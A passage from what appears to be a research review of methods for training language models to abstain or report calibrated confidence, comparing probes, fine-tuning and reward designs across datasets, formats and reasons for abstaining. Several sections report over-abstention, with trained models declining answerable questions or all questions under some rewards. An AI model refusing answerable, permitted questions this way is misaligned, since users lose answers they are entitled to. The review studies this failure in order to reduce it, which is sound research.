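| 1.5B, supervised | 12% | 8% | 69% | 45% |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 3% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 7B, none | 7% | 3% | 13% | 1% |
| 7B, supervised | 17% | 5% | 69% | 22% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that abstention is hard to carry over to new domains, and the results on MMLU and HellaSwag support this. The 7-billion-parameter model's supervised training did carry over to SQuAD, but the model also declined about a fifth of the answerable questions. SQuAD is the test most like TimeQA, so similarity again seems to matter.

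Reinforcement learning almost eliminated abstention on all three datasets, probably partly because of the reward. Right answers earned up to 2 points, right abstentions earned 1, and wrong answers and wrong abstentions earned nothing. Only 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, so a model that always abstained would have averaged 0.124 points. With no penalty for errors, guessing was usually the better choice.

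When Zhou and colleagues raised the unanswerable share to 50%, the model learned to decline every question. At that share, always abstaining earned an average of 0.5, and always answering would earn more only if the model averaged above 1 point out of 2 on the answerable questions. Reinforcement learning doesn't always transfer this badly, since An and Xu's confidence reward transferred better than fine-tuning.

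The TimeQA study trained no model on several datasets, so it shows the weakness of one narrow dataset but not whether training on more datasets would have fixed it. Its largest trained model had 7 billion parameters, and it tested transfer after reinforcement learning only on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### What probes can reveal about trained behaviour

If a probe transfers, the hidden states contain a signal of correctness that is shared across the datasets, but a model trained to abstain won't necessarily use it. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues shifted the model's hidden states along different directions. Subject-specific directions made the model favour right answers more strongly, but the general direction made it slightly worse. The general signal may be easy for a probe to detect but play little part in how the model answers.

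If a probe fails to transfer, fine-tuning may still succeed, because it can change the hidden states. Kapoor and colleagues saw this when moving from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning did worse than probes when the training data covered one group of tasks, but clearly better when it covered many. Breadth may therefore matter even more for fine-tuning than for probes, because fine-tuning is flexible enough to learn the peculiarities of a narrow dataset. When Liu and colleagues applied the original probe to the fine-tuned model without retraining it, its accuracy rose from 69% to 75%. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened a signal that was already in the hidden states.

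These fine-tuned models only judged finished answers. Few studies have directly tested breadth in models trained to state their own confidence or to abstain. Kadavath and colleagues' model predicted its own success on GSM8K better when its training covered arithmetic and other tasks as well as trivia. Steyvers and colleagues compared training on three subjects with training on one. None of these studies varied the number of datasets and the number of examples separately for abstention, so the case for breadth in abstention training is partly inferred from probes and confidence predictors.

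### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a builder has $2,000. Preparing a dataset costs $180, which covers checking its reference answers and setting up a grader, and each graded example costs $1. Users ask ten kinds of questions equally often, and each dataset covers one kind. The AUROC figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern in the studies, where extra examples soon stop helping much and training on more datasets helps only slightly with kinds of questions those datasets don't cover.

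| Datasets | Examples from each | AUROC, covered kinds | AUROC, other kinds | Average over users' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,820 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 320 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 70 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.68 | none | 0.68 |

Eight datasets work best here, mostly because they cover more of what users ask. With ten, preparation uses 90% of the budget, leaving too few examples for training to work well.

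The advantage of eight datasets over one depends on how varied the questions are. If half the questions are medical and the other nine kinds share the rest equally, a single medical dataset averages 0.71 and eight datasets including it average 0.76, so the lead falls from 0.13 to 0.05. A builder who expects this mix might take most examples from medicine and a few dozen from each of several other subjects. In either case, it makes sense to choose datasets that closely match the expected questions and to reserve some of the budget for grading a test sample from a subject left out of the training set.

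## Varying question formats, prompts and reasons for abstaining

Eight datasets on eight subjects can still make a narrow training set if all the questions are multiple-choice, all the prompts have the same wording, and every "I don't know" has the same cause. Developers can vary these too, often with little effort, since rewording a prompt or removing the answer options doesn't require new subject matter. Knowing which kinds of variety are worth adding is harder, because most experiments change several at once.

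### Two ways of giving confidence

Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to give a numerical confidence with each answer, to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right, or to do both.

The training questions came from MMLU-Pro (mostly ten-option multiple choice), GSM8K (whole-number answers) and TriviaQA (answers of a few words). The researchers sampled ten answers per question to measure self-consistency. When the model compared its confidence on two questions, the target was the question with the higher self-consistency. The target for a numerical confidence was the model's accuracy on questions with the same level of self-consistency. For example, if eight of ten answers agreed but the model was right on only 35% of such questions, the target was about 0.35.

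The table shows averages over TruthfulQA, MetaMedQA (medical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning), three datasets left out of training. "Comparisons" is the share of pairs in which the model chose the question with the higher self-consistency, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Training | GPT-4.1-mini: AUROC | ECE | Comparisons | Llama 3.1 70B: AUROC | ECE | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
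| None | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Numbers only | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Comparisons only | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

Training on numbers helped GPT-4.1-mini much less on the new datasets than on new questions from the training datasets. AUROC rose by 0.05 rather than 0.17, and ECE fell by 0.03 rather than 0.57.

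Calibration on TruthfulQA got worse for both GPT-4.1-mini and Llama, with Llama's ECE rising from 0.08 to 0.18. The choice of training questions may explain this. Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, to keep high self-consistency from dominating the data. GPT-4.1-mini got most of the remaining questions wrong, with accuracy between 21% and 49% on the matching test sets. On TruthfulQA it was right about 80% of the time, and its original confidence was already fairly accurate. If training partly taught the model to be less confident about everything, its calibration would improve where it had been overconfident and get worse on TruthfulQA.

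*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a possible reason why neither kind of training helped with the other. It found that models encode well-calibrated information about their accuracy along one direction in their hidden states and their stated confidence along another. The cosine similarity between the two directions was below 0.04. Training a model to state a number might therefore teach it to connect these directions, which wouldn't necessarily help it choose between questions. But a low cosine similarity is weak evidence by itself.

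Training on both improved every average for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama, it improved the numbers but lowered the comparison score from 0.69 to 0.66. The jointly trained models presumably saw about twice as many examples, so some of the benefit could come from the extra training. Steyvers and colleagues didn't report a version with the same total number of examples.

### Why the targets needed correcting

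Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its raw self-consistency, without converting it to accuracy. The table shows ECE on new questions from the training datasets.

| Target | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw self-consistency | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Accuracy at that level of self-consistency | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Training on raw self-consistency passed on its overconfidence, as in EliCal. AUROC barely changed, so the conversion fixed calibration without improving the ranking.

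The conversion requires questions with known answers, but not many. Ten samples give only eleven possible levels of self-consistency, so a builder needs only enough graded questions to estimate accuracy at each level. Those estimates may not hold for other subjects. Before any questions were removed, GPT-4.1-mini's raw self-consistency had an ECE of 0.29 on MMLU-Pro but only 0.08 on TriviaQA, so a correction that suits MMLU-Pro would make the model underconfident on TriviaQA. Steyvers and colleagues ran this ablation only on the training domains, so it doesn't show how well a correction transfers to new ones.

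Another ablation removed the small amount of random noise added to the numerical targets. Neither AUROC nor ECE changed much, but the model used only 12 different confidence values on TriviaQA, compared with 81 with the noise. More values allow users to set a more precise threshold.

### Changing the form of the answer

TruthfulQA, MetaMedQA and LegalBench all use multiple-choice questions, like MMLU-Pro, so the main results show transfer to new subjects but don't cover transfer to a new answer format. Steyvers and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1-mini on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other two, and these supplementary results include format changes.

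| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K | TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

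ECE fell in every case, even on TriviaQA after training on GSM8K, where the ranking got worse. The model started out very overconfident on all three sets, so ECE would be expected to fall if the model had mainly learned to be less confident. The lower ECE is therefore weak evidence that it learned to judge individual answers in a new format. Training on TriviaQA also cut accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 6%.

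Steyvers and colleagues found that training on multiple-choice questions and testing on short answers worked better than the reverse, whereas Kapoor and colleagues found this direction harder. Kapoor and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of format better because they kept the same questions and removed only the answer options. In Steyvers and colleagues' tests, the subject also changed, and they had only 800 training questions from TriviaQA, compared with 2,000 from each of the other datasets.

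Offering an option labelled "Unknown" can itself cause models to abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) replaced that label with an irrelevant word such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", and the rate at which models chose that option changed by at most 6.2 percentage points. If a training set always offers "Unknown" as an option, a model might learn to choose the odd one out. Varying the label, and sometimes offering the option on questions the model can answer, would make this shortcut less reliable.

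### Removing the instruction to admit ignorance

Many training prompts tell the model to say "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer. Users rarely include this instruction, so the model has to abstain without it.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4 and 7 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics, and a quarter of the mathematical problems were unanswerable. For short questions, a right answer earned 1 point, declining earned 0.1, and a wrong answer earned nothing. After the main training, Qwen3 4B recognised 74% to 78% of unanswerable mathematical problems in a test set, up from 6%.

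In a separate experiment, only half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When Wang and colleagues removed the instruction from every test prompt, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Unfamiliar wording can't explain the failure, because the other half of the training prompts also lacked the instruction.

This might happen because reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the model already produces, and a model may almost never abstain unless told that it can. If it abstains once in 1,000 responses without that instruction, a group of 16 samples will contain an abstention less than 2% of the time. Training would then strengthen abstention mostly on prompts that include the instruction. Supervised examples of abstaining without the instruction could solve this problem, but Wang and colleagues tested only one mix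 of prompts.

A later study found less dependence on the instruction. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, tested models with and without an instruction to abstain on *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of 20 datasets that covers reasons such as missing information, false assumptions and events after a model's training data ends. Their main score was

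F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of abstentions that were justified, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined. The table gives F1 from 0 to 100 for Qwen3 models.

| Training | 4B: with instruction | Without | 8B: with instruction | Without | 14B: with instruction | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | 72.5 | 58.6 | 71.8 | 61.7 | 64.7 | 60.8 |
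| The same, then rewards for abstaining | 74.9 | 62.3 | 74.3 | 64.0 | 68.2 | 62.5 |
| More mathematics examples | 73.3 | 67.0 | 74.9 | 66.3 | 72.4 | 64.4 |
| Comparing solutions, then mathematics | 72.1 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 66.8 | 73.4 | 66.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that rewarding abstention mainly taught the model to follow the prompt's instruction about abstaining, because its F1 score at 4 billion parameters fell from 74.9 to 62.3 without that instruction. But the model trained only on mathematics lost slightly more, falling from 72.5 to 58.6. Compared with that model, the abstention rewards raised F1 by 2.4 to 3.5 points with the instruction and by 1.7 to 3.7 without it, so the small gain carried over to prompts that didn't mention abstention.

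The last row is Li and colleagues' own method, Cognitive Pairwise Training, which uses no examples of abstaining. The model reads two solutions to a mathematical problem, along with the right answer, and learns to say which solution is better, or that both are good or both are bad. A larger model supplied the judgments, and the researchers kept only those on which at least five of eight attempts agreed. The idea is that a model that can recognise poor reasoning will notice it in its own work and abstain.

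Without the instruction, this raised F1 by 5 to 6 points over training on mathematics alone. Most of that gain didn't depend on comparing solutions. The training in the third row used a similar number of examples, about 80,000, all ordinary solutions to answerable problems. The comparison method scored 2.0 points higher than that at 14 billion parameters and 0.5 higher at 8 billion, but 2.5 lower at 4 billion. This is only weak evidence that comparing solutions helps abstention more than additional mathematics training does.

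Smaller changes in wording also affect the confidence a model reports. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) asked models for a "probability", "confidence" or "certainty" on several scales and found that larger models gave more consistent confidence across the prompts. So there is more reason to vary this wording when training a small model, although the comparison didn't involve training on varied prompts.

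### Probes across reasons for abstaining

A model may need to abstain because a problem leaves out a number, because a passage doesn't contain the answer, or because nobody knows the answer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) tested whether one internal signal covers all three reasons. They chose two datasets for each reason and trained probes on six open models to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Each probe read the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model responded.

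Probes tested on new questions from their own training dataset had an average AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. The table shows the range over the six models for probes tested on a different dataset.

| Change of dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Between two sets of mathematical problems with missing information | 0.77–0.97 |
| Between two sets of passages that may lack the answer | 0.77–0.90 |
| Between mathematics and SQuAD passages | 0.38–0.94 |
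| Between mathematics and MuSiQue passages | 0.17–0.90 |
| From questions nobody can answer to mathematics | 0.46–0.57 |

The probes transferred well when the two datasets shared a reason for abstaining. When the reasons differed, the results depended on the model and on which layer the probe used. For mathematics and SQuAD, choosing the layer using only four of the six datasets raised the AUROC range to 0.66–0.94. An AUROC of 0.17 means the probe ranked the examples mostly backwards.

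Shared reasons for abstaining may not be the only cause of the strong results. The two mathematical sets also share a subject, and the two passage sets share a format. Moving from mathematics to passages changes the reason, subject and format together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the reason.

The last row has a further problem because its questions that nobody can answer come from SelfAware, where the answerable and unanswerable questions have different sources. A simple classifier that looked only at the words could separate the two with an AUROC of 0.94, so a probe could score well by recognising a style of question. When Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the hidden states that could be predicted from the words, transfer to mathematics rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. They do not settle whether models represent this reason for abstaining separately.

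Matched pairs reduce this problem. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) paired questions that differed only in the part that made one of them unanswerable. For example, they replaced a real novel's title with an invented one, or removed the year that distinguished two films with the same name. They calculated the average difference in hidden states across 64 pairs for each reason for abstaining, then added it to or subtracted it from the model's states as it answered.

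The direction from invented names also changed how often the model abstained on ambiguous questions, and the direction from ambiguous questions changed how often it abstained on invented names. The two directions overlapped only partly, with a cosine similarity of 0.16. Directions from matched pairs had stronger effects than directions from separately collected questions, possibly in part because the test questions were also matched pairs. Itai and colleagues used only two models, of 3 and 4 billion parameters, and didn't test new datasets.

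Even when a signal for when to abstain carries over to a new dataset, the threshold may not. Kamiński and colleagues used probes trained on some datasets to decide when a model should abstain on another. In two models, the probes triggered abstention on 94% to 99% of mathematical problems and on no SQuAD questions, although half of each set was answerable. Within each dataset, the probes still ranked questions better than chance in seven of eight cases. They also improved on the models' usual behaviour, but a one-line prompt asking the model to abstain did better in all four models tested.

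The probes also failed when the missing information arrived over several messages. Kamiński and colleagues wrote 423 conversations in which a user gradually supplied the details of a task. Probes trained on single questions usually classified the model as having enough information one or two messages too early. Training the probes on conversations raised AUROC to about 0.93, but a classifier using only the user's words reached 0.91.

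### When the reason stays the same but training transfers badly

In *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026), a shared reason for abstaining was not enough for methods trained on labels to carry over to new datasets. The paper used four datasets, two of them versions of MuSiQue, in which a passage may or may not contain the answer. Each method learned from one dataset to judge whether the passage was sufficient to answer the question. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5 7B, where guessing would score 50%.

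| Method | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 71% | 71% |
| Difference between average hidden states | 83% | 80% |
| Small network that edits the hidden states | 84% | 68% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 91% | 69% |

Fine-tuning did best on the training dataset, but on other datasets it did worse than asking the untrained model. Taking the difference between two averages lost only about 2 points. This method also uses answerability labels, but only to calculate the averages. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern in three other models.

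The comparison favours the simple method because it received a new threshold for each dataset. Luo and colleagues set this threshold at the middle of the scores for unlabelled questions from the new dataset, which works well when exactly half are unanswerable. They didn't adjust the two trained methods, so part of the loss could come from a bad threshold rather than a bad ranking. Most builders don't know the share of unanswerable questions in advance, so they would need a small labelled sample to set the threshold.

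Kapoor and colleagues' fine-tuned weights transferred better, but those weights were trained on 16 datasets, while Luo and colleagues used one dataset at a time. The variety of training datasets seems to matter more for fine-tuning than for probes.

### Abstention that spreads to new reasons

Probes can't show whether a model trained to abstain for one reason will abstain for another. Li and colleagues partly tested this by training models on about 23,000 unanswerable mathematical problems and 57,000 answerable ones. With or without the instruction, these models had higher F1 on AbstentionBench than models trained with Cognitive Pairwise Training, so abstention did spread beyond mathematics. But over-abstention spread too, and at 14 billion parameters without the instruction, accuracy on answerable questions was 77%, compared with 85% for the pairwise method.

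*DeclineCraft* (2026) found a larger drawback when it tested abstention models outside their training setting. Its questions require models to combine retrieved documents with their own knowledge. Trust-Align, a method for training models to abstain, raised the share of unanswerable questions that a 3-billion-parameter model declined from 36% to 89%. But the model then attempted only 44% of the answerable questions, and its answer accuracy fell from 49% to 23%. Another trained model, Abstain-R1, declined 88% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash also declined 88% of the unanswerable questions, and it attempted 79% of the answerable ones.

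Li and colleagues got a more encouraging result in a test with conflicting sources, where they gave 4-billion-parameter models 458 questions with retrieved passages. The models were supposed to abstain when the sources reached no consensus, a reason that didn't appear in their abstention training. The table shows average accuracy over eight attempts.

| Training | Sources agree | Some sources outdated | No consensus |
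|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 51% | 42% |
| Mathematics only | 77% | 57% | 32% |
| The same, then rewards for abstaining | 76% | 58% | 39% |
| Comparing solutions, then mathematics | 80% | 62% | 35% |

Training rewarded abstention on problems with missing information or false premises. These rewards raised correct abstention on questions with conflicting sources by 7 points and had little effect on the answerable questions. The untrained model still abstained correctly more often than the rewarded model, so the rewards mainly restored abstention that training on mathematics had removed. This result comes from one small model on one test, but it shows that abstention can carry over to a new reason for abstaining without widespread over-abstention.

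Some reasons for abstaining may need their own training examples. AbstentionBench found that ordinary post-training, the stages after pretraining, made models decline more unanswerable questions overall, but not those whose context left out necessary information. For such questions, asking for the missing detail is often better than declining. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, built 120,000 training problems by altering a necessary condition in one of six ways. Their reward was 1 for asking about the gap, 0.6 for an answer conditional on the unknown value, 0.3 for abstaining, and −1 for guessing without mentioning the gap.

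On two outside sets of unanswerable mathematical problems, Qwen3 8B scored 52 and 47 after this training, compared with 46 and 43 after training to say "I don't know". The scoring favoured the first method because it gave more credit for asking, which only that method had taught. Both sets also involved the same broad reason for abstaining. Tong and colleagues trained on all six alterations, so their results can't show whether training on several of them helped with new ones.

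### Which kinds of variety have separate evidence

The best test of one kind of variation on its own is of how models express confidence. Steyvers and colleagues trained models on the same three subjects to give confidence as numbers, as comparisons, or both, although the number of examples probably changed too. Developers whose users need both should train on both and check that neither gets worse.

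Kapoor and colleagues changed only the answer format between training and testing, which measures the damage from a mismatch but doesn't test whether a mixture of formats prevents it. Wang and colleagues showed that including examples whose prompts lack the instruction can fail completely, at least with reinforcement learning. Neither study compared several mixtures.

The biggest gap is that none of these studies compared training on one reason for abstaining with training on several while keeping the number of examples fixed. One could train a model on 6,000 problems with missing information, train another on 2,000 examples for each of three reasons, and test both on a fourth reason. Testing both on matched answerable questions as well would show whether the second model had become better at recognising when to abstain or had just learned to abstain more often.

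## Mixing abstention examples with ordinary training data

Developers who train a model to abstain usually also fine-tune it on ordinary instruction data, and often on mathematics or new facts. Mixing in ordinary examples keeps the model useful, because a model trained almost entirely on abstentions may learn to decline everything. The abstention examples can also stop the other training from removing the model's tendency to say "I don't know".

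A model can retain abstention through further training without extending it to new domains. For example, a model that declines questions about imaginary animals, and still declines them after learning the terms of some contracts, has only retained an old behaviour. Most experiments on mixing show this kind of retention, or test only the subjects used in training. Two studies, one on unanswerable mathematics problems and one on removing unfamiliar claims, did find effects on new kinds of questions.

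### How mathematics training removes abstention

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every problem had an answer, so saying "I don't know" never earned a reward. After training, all four models declined fewer unanswerable questions, a loss the paper calls the hallucination tax. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined 30% of the problems in UMWP, a human-written set of unanswerable word problems, before training and 8% after.

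To prevent this, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of the training problems unanswerable. The model could delete a key fact, make a key fact vague, add an impossible condition, refer to something the problem never mentioned, or remove the question. For example, it changed a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2,015 into one about subsets of "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a sample and judged that 87% of the changes had worked, so roughly an eighth of the "I don't know" labels were probably wrong.

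The new reward was 1 for solving an answerable problem or for saying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The table compares models trained on the original problems with models trained on a set in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable. The last column shows average accuracy on five sets of answerable mathematics problems.

| Model | UMWP: declined | New o3-mini problems: declined | Unanswerable factual questions: declined | Answerable mathematics: accuracy |
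|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 53% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 53% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 34% → 32% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 49% → 47% |

The three larger models declined to answer about 80% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP, while their accuracy on GSM8K, which has similar but answerable problems, fell by only 2 to 5 points. This is good evidence that abstention transfers to a new source within mathematics. The models can't have relied only on traces of o3-mini's editing, because people wrote the UMWP problems.

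The cost was higher on some hard problems. On a 2023 competition set, accuracy fell by 3 to 10 points. The reward may explain part of this. Let *u* be the chance that a problem is unanswerable and *a* the model's chance of solving it if it has an answer. Abstaining earns *u* on average and answering earns (1 − *u*)*a*, so abstaining pays when

*u* > *a*/(1 + *a*)

If the model solves nearly all problems of some type (*a* = 0.9), it should abstain only when *u* is above 47%. If it solves few of them (*a* = 0.1), it should abstain when *u* is above 9%. So when a tenth of the training problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it does best by declining the hardest problems, even though most of them have answers.

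### How many unanswerable problems to add

Shi and colleagues also tried shares of 1%, 30% and 50%. At 1%, or about 400 problems, the models abstained barely more often than with none. A share of 10% was enough for the two larger Qwen models, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 30% and then declined about 90% of the unanswerable questions. The right share therefore depends on the model, and a builder who tests only one small share might wrongly conclude that mixing doesn't work.

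Making half of the training problems unanswerable reduced average accuracy on answerable problems from 55% to about 45% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's accuracy stayed between 50% and 53% at every share of unanswerable problems.

Even so, these losses are smaller than we would expect, given the reward, from a model that couldn't recognise unanswerable problems. The threshold *a*/(1 + *a*) is never above one half, so at a 50% share such a model would earn the most reward by declining everything. Zhou and colleagues' model declined everything when half of its TimeQA questions were unanswerable. In mathematics, the models evidently learned to tell some unanswerable problems from answerable ones.

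### Whether the mathematics examples help with facts

The factual questions in the table come from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. After training on unanswerable math problems, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct declined to answer 99% of these questions, up from 9%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the model learned to reason about the limits of its knowledge, but a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%.

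The experiment left out SelfAware's answerable questions, and the training data gives some reason to suspect that the models would have over-abstained on them. Training included many answerable mathematics problems, so a model that declined all mathematics would have lost reward, but it included no answerable factual questions to discourage the model from declining those. Both larger Qwen models also declined more of the factual questions than of the new o3-mini problems, which were much closer to their training data. That could mean the factual questions were more obviously unanswerable, or that the models declined almost anything that wasn't mathematics.

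Li and colleagues, whose tests count both kinds of error, found much smaller gains from rewarding abstention on unanswerable mathematics. Shi and colleagues also told the model in every training prompt to reply "I don't know" when it didn't know the answer. Wang and colleagues' model stopped abstaining when the instruction was missing, so the high rates here may not hold for ordinary users' prompts.

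### Rewarding shorter reasoning

Another approach changes the reward for the reasoning before the answer. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* that reasoning models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, even though the first quarter of the reasoning was usually enough to identify the missing information. The rest might be repeated attempts to solve the problem, which could lead the model to answer instead of abstaining.

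The reward combines the correctness of the final response with a penalty for continuing to reason after the model has worked out whether anything is missing. Several models of about 4 billion parameters and one of 8 billion trained on a mixture of about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions. On average, abstention performance improved by 14.7% and the reasoning became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer.

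Most of the training questions called for abstention, which may explain some of the improvement over the original models. The training and test questions also came from the same two benchmarks, AbstentionBench and a set of school mathematics problems with one value removed. The result shows that models can reason more briefly and abstain better on familiar kinds of questions, but it isn't evidence of transfer to new ones.

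### Ordinary answers that teach a model to guess

Ordinary instruction data can work against abstention even if it contains no unanswerable questions. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know makes it hallucinate more, though this rarely happens if training stops after a few passes through the data. The finding fits Kang and colleagues' account of how models learn to guess.

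Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested this with carefully written instruction data. They mainly used LFRQA, which contains long answers to questions in seven fields, including biomedicine and finance. Their method, UNIT, splits each training answer into claims and estimates how familiar each claim is to the model. At every word or piece of a word in a claim, it looks at the alternatives the model considers likely and sorts them by meaning. The claim's uncertainty is

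1 − Π *S*<sub>i</sub>/(*S*<sub>i</sub> + *C*<sub>i</sub>)

where *S*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of alternatives that keep the meaning at position *i*, *C*<sub>i</sub> is the probability of those that contradict it, and Π means multiplying over all positions. Suppose a training answer gives a town's population. At the number, the model puts 30% on ways of writing the same figure, 50% on other figures and 20% on unrelated continuations. The ratio is 30/80, or 0.375. If the model is sure of every other word, the claim's uncertainty is 0.625.

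One version of UNIT removes the most uncertain quarter of all claims and has another language model rewrite what is left. If a training answer has no claims left, it becomes an apology that gives no information. The researchers asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people and for descriptions of 500 things without Wikipedia pages. The table shows the share of claims that a fact-checking system could verify.

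| Model and amount of LFRQA | Biographies: original data | Biographies: claims removed | Descriptions: original data | Descriptions: claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 10% | 57% | 60% | 82% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all | 50% | 71% | 74% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, 10% | 41% | 55% | 80% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, all | 50% | 54% | 81% | 83% |

Removing unfamiliar claims helped in every case. Neither task appeared in the training data, so the effect of the ordinary answers carried over to new prompts. Llama's responses also became less accurate with more of the original data, but Qwen's did not.

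These figures measure accuracy, not abstention, and a model can become more accurate by saying less. GPT-4o judged whether each response was more informative than a baseline model's, ignoring whether it was true. With all of LFRQA, removing claims cut Llama's informativeness score on biographies from 16 to 10 out of 100. Becker and colleagues' biography experiment is more direct evidence that familiar training answers help preserve abstention.

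Another version of UNIT keeps the original answers and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure about. This preserved the detail in the answers, and the trained models learned to flag uncertain claims on the new tasks. Their accuracy, averaged over uncertain and certain claims, was 57% to 72%, where guessing would score 50%. But when Wu and colleagues tested how well the flags separated false claims from true ones, the models scored only 50% to 55%. This is partly because models can be confident in false claims. Even using the uncertainty measure directly, with the best possible threshold, rarely scored above 65%.

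### Training answers cut to fit the model

A builder can also keep unfamiliar facts out of the training data by starting from the model's own answers. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2026) did this for biographies, mathematics, medicine and programming. The pretrained model first writes several responses to each training prompt. A larger model then checks each response against a reference to find the mistakes.

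The claims in a biography don't depend on one another, so HALT deletes the false ones and keeps the rest. In mathematics, medicine and programming, each step depends on earlier ones, so HALT cuts the response at the first error. If a five-step solution goes wrong at step four, the training response contains the first three steps followed by "Unsure from here". The method can therefore teach a model to abstain partway through a response, whereas in most abstention datasets the model must either answer in full or decline.

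The builder sets the model's level of caution by choosing which sampled responses to train on. Responses with more errors lose more of their content, so training on them makes the model more cautious. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained one Llama 3 70B model at a cautious setting on equal shares of all four subjects. It got 87% of its statements and steps right, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, its responses contained only about 25% of the correct content needed for a full answer, roughly half as much as after ordinary fine-tuning.

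Suppose fully answering a set of questions takes 100 correct statements. Based on these averages, the ordinary model would give about 47 right statements and 45 wrong ones, and the HALT model would give about 25 right and 4 wrong. If each right statement earns one point, the HALT model scores higher when each wrong statement loses more than about half a point.

The study doesn't test transfer to new subjects, because the training and test questions came from the same four datasets. It also provides only weak evidence that the model remained generally useful. GPT-5 rated a HALT model's responses above the original model's about half of the time, but the prompts came from those same datasets. The HALT model's responses were rated higher in 66% of the comparisons on biographies and only 42% to 45% on the other subjects.

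### Keeping abstention while a model learns new facts

Sometimes a developer wants the model to learn facts it doesn't know, such as company records or recent news, and so can't remove unfamiliar material from the training data. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) showed in *SEAT* how much this training can weaken abstention. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on invented contracts, invented authors or news from after the models' training data ended. They then asked the models about unrelated invented things, such as the lifespan of a mythical creature with a random name.

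Before learning the new facts, both models reliably admitted ignorance of such things. The table shows how often human judges found that they still did so afterward.

| Training | Llama: contracts | Llama: authors | Llama: news | Qwen: contracts | Qwen: authors | Qwen: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New facts only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New facts and equal numbers of abstention examples | 81% | 49% | 65% | 64% | 73% | 78% |
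| SEAT | 95% | 98% | 98% | 99% or more | 99% | 99% or more |

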